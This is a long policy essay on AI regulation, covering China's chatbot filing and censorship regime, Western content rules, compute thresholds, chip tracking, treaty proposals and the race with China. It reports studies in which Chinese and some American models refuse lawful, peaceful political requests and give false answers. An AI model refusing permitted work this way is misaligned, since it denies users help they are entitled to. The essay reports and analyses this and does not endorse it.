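Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records 302 services that had completed the national filing by the end of 2024. The total rose to 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and to 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By that October, local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model already filed. The system does not keep most companies off the market. The notices list only services that succeeded, so they do not show how many applicants gave up or what the others changed to pass.

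Checks on AI systems continue after launch. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report on a 2025 campaign, in which the developer Baichuan dropped "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic material. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that officials removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts in a 2026 campaign. Its stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all tightened their review of their chatbots' training data and output.

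Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, either visibly or in the file's data. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes labelling as a main reason for tougher enforcement, and Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports penalties for the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI. Labels help officials trace where a video came from, which is useful against fraud and also against dissidents, although the labels themselves do not forbid any speech.

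China's newest addition to these rules covers AI companions and took effect on 15 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors, encourage suicide or manipulate users' emotions, and they must step in when a user's life seems to be in danger. Many Western child-safety campaigners would support these requirements. The same article of the rules also bans content that promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but officials can also order a provider to close the service.

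### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

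Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models tested.

Chinese training data, which already reflects decades of censorship, could explain part of why Chinese models refuse more often than others. But Pan and Xu found that a model's origin mattered more than the language of the question, the opposite of what they would expect if training data explained the whole gap. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 measures. This suggests that regulation may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM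 is only one model and had academic origins, and Pan and Xu say that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu and colleagues used a more controlled design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Kimi, a Chinese model, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

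| Refusals, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to help organise people and 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 54 percent of requests to organise in support of the government. This fits older research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a lot of criticism but delete posts that could bring people together.

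The models were cruder than those censors, however. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three that never declined this task correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time. So the models can make this distinction, but their refusals do not reflect it. One would expect this from companies afraid of a penalty, though general safety training or the training data might also explain it. Such refusals may not suit the government, which learns about corrupt officials and failed policies from the complaints it tolerates.

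The American models in the table also refused far more often when a request was about China, even though no Chinese regulator approves them, so Chinese regulation may not fully explain the pattern. Their developers may have trained them to be careful about countries where a protester can go to prison.

Counting refusals in English can also mislead. The Chinese models deflected without openly refusing in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese, but in only 2 percent of those in English. The results also depend on which questions are asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked a broader range of topics and found that DeepSeek refused less than 3 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But DeepSeek's refusals clustered on subjects such as the persecution of intellectuals in China.

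AI models can acquire a political slant even if no rule governs what they say. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among them. A government that controls a language's newspapers can influence foreign models trained on them. Restrictions that a developer trains into an open-weight model can also spread when people copy it.

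### Content rules in democracies

On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires accuracy and candour about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks the principles, the vendor may have to pay for the model's removal.

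The case for the order is that a buyer may decide what to buy, and the order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Vendors can also show that they comply largely by disclosing documents, such as the standing instructions they give the model, which is very different from being tested on a bank of forbidden questions. But the order's neutrality is one-sided, since the only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies also sell much the same model to the government and to everyone else, so a term in a federal contract can change what ordinary users read. After seeing the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic, a company might fear worse consequences than losing one contract.

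Two weeks before the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had challenged chatbots' opinions more directly. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to order the last five presidents by their record on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the rankings might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records on how the companies shape their models' answers. He also hinted that the companies could lose their federal immunity for content that others post.

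A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so it is hard to see how it could be deceptive, and the First Amendment would probably have defeated a lawsuit. The letters still closely resemble Dwarkesh Patel's example of officials who call criticism of tariffs manipulative, except that Bailey needed no AI law. Microsoft got a letter even though, by the account Bailey relied on, its chatbot had declined to rank the presidents. A company may conclude from this that only a flattering answer will avoid official scrutiny.

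A single chatbot answer brought India close to licensing AI models. In February 2024 Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist, and a minister said that the answer broke Indian law. About a week later the government told platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or "under-tested" models to the public. It dropped the requirement within two weeks, after an outcry from start-ups.

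India's binding rules on synthetic media came into force on 20 February 2026. Platforms must label realistic AI-generated audio and video, and large ones must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answer. The same amendments cut the time for obeying a takedown order from 36 hours to three for all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. The shorter deadline may spare victims of faked videos a great deal of harm, but it leaves platforms almost no time to assess whether an order against political satire is lawful, so most will delete the content before checking.

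The EU mostly requires disclosure. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required that people be able to tell when they are talking to a machine and that anyone who publishes a deepfake say so, with lighter rules for satire and art. The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and "civic discourse", with fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation under that law into Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, after it produced sexualised images of real people. Few would defend those images, but the law's vaguer terms, such as "civic discourse", raise the same problem as "systemic risk" in the AI Act.

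The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared AI laws in the United States, the EU, Brazil, South Korea, India and China in *That Violates My Policies* (2025). It ranked the United States as the most protective of expression and China as the least. That seems right as a ranking of laws, but officials in the top-ranked country can still pressure companies over what their chatbots say, as Missouri's did.

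*Freedom on the Net 2025*, Freedom House's broader assessment of internet freedom, found that it had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. China and Myanmar shared the lowest score, 9 out of 100, and scores also fell in half of the 18 countries rated free. The 2023 edition counted at least 22 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. Most of those laws regulate online platforms rather than the safety of AI models.

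### Do safety laws lead to content rules?

The record mostly suggests that rules on what AI systems may say and rules on AI safety have separate origins. China censored the internet for decades before it had chatbots, and Pan and Xu treat its AI rules as an extension of that system. According to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*, the country's early AI rules focused on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on ethics or autonomous agents. So in China the content rules came first and much of the safety regulation followed. The administration that issued the American order had revoked its predecessor's AI safety order six months earlier. Missouri relied on consumer law, and India amended its rules for internet platforms. California and New York passed laws against catastrophic risk that do not regulate the political opinions a model expresses.

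The best argument for a connection between AI regulation and authoritarian control is that both can use the same enforcement system. To enforce its content rules, China needed a filing office, test questions, a pass mark and the power to suspend a service. A government worried about biological weapons might build the same system, and a later government could quickly add questions about the president to the test. The Chinese standard combines the two purposes, listing both incitement to subversion and breach of privacy as "safety" risks. Its translators note that the Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan*, also means security.

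Something similar has happened on a small scale in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which mentioned misinformation and diversity. On the day Trump signed the order on "woke AI", his administration's AI Action Plan called for removing those references, along with any to climate change. The original drafters had brought contested political topics into a document about risk, and the next government tried to edit them to suit its own views. This had little effect because nobody could be fined under the framework, but the same edit to a mandatory test would have changed what companies had to build.

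This argument has force against licensing and against mandatory tests whose questions officials can rewrite. It has much less force against transparency rules, because they don't include a test that officials could add questions to.

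## Monitoring chips and computing power

Model reviews and content rules apply to companies that have a product to sell. To find dangerous AI during training, a government has to monitor something that training needs. Algorithms and data are hard to monitor because people can copy them in seconds. Chips are easier because officials can count them and very few companies can make the best ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, usually in large buildings that use as much electricity as a small town.

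*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit training compute. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. They would rather limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, whereas developers can estimate compute in advance.

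How useful such monitoring would be to an authoritarian government depends largely on what it reveals. Some methods mainly measure how much computing power someone uses, as an electricity meter does for a household's power. Others come closer to showing what the computing power is used for.

### Reporting above a compute threshold

The least intrusive measure is a reporting requirement. A developer whose training run passes the threshold must tell officials that the model exists, roughly how much compute it used and what safety work the company has done. Officials do not see the code, the training data or anything that users type. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also required owners of very large chip clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power.

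The main difficulty is choosing the compute threshold. California and New York chose 10^26 operations and the EU chose 10^25. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these had advanced the frontier, so the American thresholds can miss models that are among the best in the world. The strongest models may still exceed those thresholds. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26.

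Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 training operations for large developers, though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks thinks this is far too low, about 100 times below the leading models, and that it could raise costs for smaller developers. Kaplan's figures weaken the claim of a 100-fold gap, since a model trained with just under 10^26 operations is only about ten times above the threshold. Sacks's point about smaller developers is stronger, because many start-ups can raise the money for a run of 10^25 operations. Such a run costs about $14 million if a chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

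California's legislators amended SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, to cover only models that cost at least $100 million in compute to train, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount. A cost threshold spares start-ups, but it also exempts capable models that cost less to train. Wrongly covering or exempting a model matters more if the threshold triggers a licence requirement than if it triggers a reporting requirement.

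OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one such measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that it ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful. Officials would also have to trust the developer's figure or get access to the model to check it.

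### Identity checks on cloud customers

Many developers rent their chips, so a government can require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers and report to the government any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have kept each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses. The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office a year later.

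A provider can notice such a run without reading anybody's code, because it needs to know the number of chips and the length of the rental to bill the customer. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips rented for 30 days can perform about 10^25 operations. The identity check is more intrusive, because a provider has to check every customer to find the foreign ones and therefore also creates files on citizens.

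Congress may soon go further than identity checks. The annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Officials could then refuse customers access as well as identify them.

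### Location checks on chips

The defence bill would also require companies to track their chips, using language from the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The purpose is to catch smugglers who evade American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

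Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved it 42–0, according to Legis1. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department may choose the mechanism, such as on-site audits, statements by the company that it still has its chips, or signals from the chips themselves.

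In the signalling method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Using several servers can narrow the area, though not to a particular room.

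Researchers at CSET compared five kinds of location check and concluded that only physical inspections and signal timing were secure, accurate and verifiable enough. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, signal timing always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Timing still has serious limitations, however, according to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers. Rehman (2026) observes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence.

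The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, says that signal timing protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. That seems right for the location check alone, which shows where a chip is but not what it computes. The requirement applies to exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in American data centres. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or somebody tampered with it. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip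 Security Act*, the Senate version would also phase in stronger protections later. Critics worried about the control governments might gain have more reason to watch these protections, because once every chip contains software that must answer a distant server, a future rule could require the software to report the chip's workload or switch the chip off.

### A treaty that caps training

Unlike these tools, which all leave developers free to train, treaty proposals would restrict training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute, and MIRI's 2025 draft explains in much more detail how such a ban might work. The United States and China would lead its coalition, and a technical body would run the inspections.

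| Size of training run | Rule in MIRI's draft | What inspectors see |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | All training code and data, and copies of the model on request |
| Over 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | The same access where an exception applies |

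The ban would cover training runs as small as 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. To enforce it, governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second each, they would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The draft relies on this delay to make illegal training impractical.

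Inspectors would have supervised, logged access to the data and could not take copies away. Even so, a company in Denmark that trained a medium-sized model would need written consent from a representative of the Chinese government. The two leading states would have to agree on any new policy, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. These vetoes would protect the two governments from each other, but would give much less protection to citizens of either country or to a third country that both governments want to keep out.

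Scher and colleagues accept that officials could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a private company builds superintelligence and manages to control it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their comparison depends on the forecast that superintelligence is near and that so few people could control it. For anyone who doubts either part, the proposal creates a definite new authority to prevent a rather speculative one.

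### Data centres and people

David Johnston, who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that strict control of the world's compute would give great power to whoever ran it, because the control has to be severe and so much depends on compute. He thinks this creates a substantial risk of a permanent authoritarian society, especially if governments set up the controls while democracy is already weakening. He thinks such a society could be worse than extinction because it could include vast suffering. He still considers some export controls and identity checks justifiable.

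Supporters of compute monitoring reply that watching a few hundred large data centres is very different from watching people. Unlike the universal surveillance that Nick Bostrom imagined, counting the chips in a data centre does not require cameras in homes. Similarly, governments already inspect nuclear plants without spying on everyone who uses electricity.

Johnston disputes the nuclear comparison. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without examining what electricity customers do. AI chips have many uses, and customers' work runs on the chips themselves. The same data center may handle a training run, a hospital's patient records and a newspaper's drafts. The comparison is therefore persuasive for monitoring that counts chips or measures electricity, but much weaker for monitoring that examines what the chips are processing.

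### Checking training without reading it

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, whose work Johnston discusses, proposed one method meant to verify a limit on training without exposing the code or data. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model, a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the parameters. The developer keeps the full record of the run. Later an inspector picks some of the fingerprints, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the short stretches of training that led to them. If the results match, the developer's account of the run is probably true, and the inspector can add up the compute without reading the data.

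The inspector needs to check only a small sample of a long run. If 1 percent of the stretches in the run are false, repeating 300 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false stretch.

This approach does not cover chips that the inspector does not know about, and it requires hardware that the owner cannot tamper with. In another approach, remote attestation, the chip sends a signed statement identifying the software it is running. Scher and colleagues say attestation and similar methods are at an early stage. They warn that even finished versions could fail if the chips' locations were unknown, because an owner could decline to update the chip's software. Their proposed treaty would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips while engineers develop less intrusive methods.

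Johnston is more pessimistic. He spent many months looking for a mechanism that would identify only the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that probably none exists. Shavit's method could avoid this problem if the rule were a plain cap on computing power, because the inspector would only have to verify a quantity. But MIRI's draft also limits medium-sized runs to approved techniques, and checking this requires reading the code.

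### How long a threshold lasts

Even perfect verification would not keep the number of monitored sites small. An H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, and about 40 percent of that, or 4×10^14, is a reasonable rate for real training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 7,900 chip-years. That could mean 7,900 chips running for a year or nearly 32,000 for three months, either of which would be hard to hide.

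But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute required would fall by a factor of 6^5, or 7,776, in five years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year.

| Years from now | Chip-years needed, at sixfold a year | Chip-years needed, at threefold a year |
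|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 1,320 | 2,640 |
| 3 | 37 | 290 |
| 5 | 1 | 33 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 1.2 |

At the faster rate, by the end of 2031 a single chip could train a model as capable as today's models trained with 10^26 operations in one year. Sixteen chips, the most that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, could do it in a little over three weeks. At the slower rate, this would happen about three years later.

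So the reply about a few hundred data centres is true for now, but it will stop being true for any fixed level of capability. A government that wanted to keep that capability out of private hands would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, as Jeremy Howard predicted in 2023. Scher and colleagues anticipate this, but they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try, so their treaty restricts research on better algorithms instead. Enforcing that would involve interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work on perhaps tens of thousands of researchers.

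Monitoring is easier if a government only wants to know what the most advanced developers are doing. It can raise the threshold as they build larger models, so the number of sites can stay small. But it then stops watching older capabilities once they become cheap. That may be acceptable for hacking, where defenders would have had five years to repair their software, though less so for biological weapons.

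The calculation assumes that the rate of progress holds for five years and that the owner of the single chip knows the best methods. Companies keep many of their methods secret, which would delay everyone else. It also assumes that improvements work on small runs as well as large ones, which is doubtful. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses techniques whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In its hypothetical example, one design multiplies efficiency by only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but by 4 in a run of 10^25. If much recent progress is like this, gains measured on large runs overstate what somebody with one chip could do. Memory is also an obstacle because an H100 has 80 gigabytes, and a capable model may not fit on it during training.

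Other errors would bring the date forward. The calculation leaves out improvements in chips, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects that algorithmic progress may speed up as AI does more of the research. Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that the starting point may be too high. The LessWrong user backslashN took the disclosure as bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to matter, if they aren't already. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that a model like Fable would still take at least 10^26 operations with the newest methods.

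### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies by their spending instead of setting thresholds for individual models. They suggest that the rules apply to companies that spend $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Officials would find that figure in a company's accounts, so they would not have to inspect its chips to decide whether the law applied. The rule would also cover dangers that a limit on each model misses, such as careless protection of a valuable algorithm or hundreds of small models working together.

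A law's requirements can make monitoring necessary again. A California bill of December 2026, SB 27, would cover developers that spend over $1 billion on frontier research and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. It would limit the share of compute they use for research and development, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors. Enforcing such a limit requires establishing whether a company's chips are being used for research or to serve customers, which is harder than reading its accounts.

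Regulating companies does not solve the problem of the single chip either, because a group that trained a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars would fall far below any spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach leaves such a group to ordinary criminal law, so the government has no reason to monitor anyone's computer. It also limits the regulator to five to ten companies in the United States, by their count. This protects everyone else from the regulator but makes each of those companies easier to single out.

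## Whether regulation slows a country down and helps its rivals

The argument that regulation helps rival states starts from the fact that a law covering only the five to ten largest American developers does not slow their Chinese competitors. OpenAI made this argument in a March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan. The company counted 781 AI bills in American states and warned that China could benefit from the "regulatory arbitrage" they created. It also asked for the right to train on copyrighted material, and wrote that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

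Opening a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz credited America's economic lead over Europe to its light regulation of the early internet, and he wanted the same approach to AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", blaming China's cheaper energy and the prospect of 50 sets of state rules in America. Within hours he softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". David Sacks, whose telephone call helped to stop the first draft of Trump's order on model reviews, had said in June 2025 that China was three to six months behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of such a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win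 "the AI War".

People who argue that regulation slows a country down and helps its rivals rarely say how many weeks or months a particular rule would delay it. The delay can be roughly estimated, though, and it varies enormously between kinds of rule.

### How large the American lead is

In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each test problem's difficulty together, then measured the lag as the time since American models had the same ability. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to publish, its model looked only about two months behind.

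Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap between Chinese and US models in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an index of general capability from the research institute Epoch AI. The gap was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on another popular index, which gives more than half its weight to coding and agent tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking, the capability that worries governments most. The gap has been fairly steady over the longer term, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months since 2023 and a range of four to 14, by Epoch AI's count.

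Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. These figures are hard to convert to months because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum score on a test.

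By late November the trend may have reversed again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Five to eight months is a reasonable range for the American lead in released models. The true lead may be larger, since scaling01 argues that American companies test their models for longer and were holding back their best ones that summer because of legal uncertainty.

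### A delay, a drag and a halt

Regulation can slow a country's AI in three ways that critics often run together.

A delay before release postpones sales while research continues. Suppose officials hold every new American model for 30 days. A Chinese model that was eight months behind the best public American one would then be seven months behind. The gap would stay at seven months because the delays do not accumulate from one model to the next.

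A rule that makes research itself slower or more expensive sets a developer back further the longer it applies. If a rule takes 2 percent of a developer's research budget for three years, and progress is proportional to spending, the developer loses 2 percent of 156 weeks, or about three weeks.

A halt stops work on more capable models altogether, so each month of it delays American developers by a month. In the table, Chinese developers are assumed to continue at the same speed whatever the Americans do.

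| American rule, in force for three years | Lead lost | Left of a five-month lead | Left of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day wait before each release | 1 month, in public models only | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2% drag on research | 0.7 months | 4.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 10% drag on research | 3.6 months | 1.4 months | 4.4 months |
| One-year halt, then no rule | 12 months | None; China leads by 7 | None; China leads by 4 |

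The first row is a little too simple. A month without sales deprives a company of money for research. Companies also use their newest model to help build the next one, and the White House framework restricts employees' access to a model during its review, so a wait before release can slow development of the next one. But the wait also holds back Chinese developers, who cannot train on a model's answers until they have access to it.

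That dependence matters even more in the last row. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) splits China's capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and training on American models' answers. If the Americans stopped, there would soon be nothing new to copy. If Chinese progress then fell to half its speed, a one-year American halt would reduce the lead by six months instead of 12, so an eight-month lead would shrink to two months instead of disappearing. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress would actually slow. The gap has been steady since 2023, which is what one would expect if China depended heavily on American work, but also if both countries were simply advancing at the same rate.

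This became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on risks could keep up. Within days, Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the proposal would help China. The argument has numerical support, because halving the speed of American research for a year would lose six months of progress, which is more than the entire American lead on some measures.

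In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow frontier AI development because its main advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, which matters more than a few months of research. As AI does more of the research, having nine times the chips becomes more like having nine times the researchers, so the United States could slow down and still speed up again faster than China. Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its compute when American companies cannot, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The failure of export controls looks the most serious, because a change in trade policy could remove the compute advantage that the argument depends on.

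Most people who want a full halt want it to bind China too, as MIRI's draft treaty would. If both sides obey such a halt, the leading country keeps its lead, so the argument that a halt would help a rival depends on the rival cheating.

### What safety rules cost

The best-known estimate of the burden from existing safety laws comes from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. It starts from the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, which Alexander guesses are $5 million and $15 million. A large company might pay $25 million for the same work. Training a future GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten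 times higher, or 1 percent. The next likely requirements, outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1 percent.

A 2 percent rise in costs would cut a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. Alexander values the tenfold advantage at one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the 2 percent difference is worth three to six days. This is well below the three weeks in the table because this method assumes diminishing returns to extra spending.

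The training cost estimate now looks much too high. Jared Kaplan's disclosure about compute implies that the final training runs of most 2026 Claude models cost under about $140 million at ordinary rental prices, and $25 million of tests would be 18 percent of $140 million. A developer's whole research budget is a fairer comparison, because it includes salaries, experiments and failed runs. The tests would take 0.25 percent of a $10 billion annual research budget and 2.5 percent of a $1 billion one. Alexander's conclusion holds for the largest developers, but a fixed duty takes a larger share of a smaller company's budget.

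Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's facts but disputes what counts as a burden. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, yet it slows the business by far more than that because other people have to wait for its answers. The essay grants that Facebook presumably keeps its lawyers because they prevent something worse, but this does not reduce the slowdown. It also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 2001 attacks.

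Research on French employment law gives this objection some support. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied rules that apply once a company has 50 employees. When new export opportunities arose, companies just below that size increased their patenting less than others did, presumably because growing would bring them under the rules. The economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4 percent, roughly twice the direct burden. Applying the same ratio to a 2 percent drag on AI research would increase the delay from three weeks to nearly seven. The comparison is loose, since no frontier developer will stay small to avoid publishing a safety plan. To lose most of a five-month lead over three years, the drag would have to reach about 10 percent, five times Alexander's figure. That seems unlikely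 under a transparency rule but quite possible under licensing.

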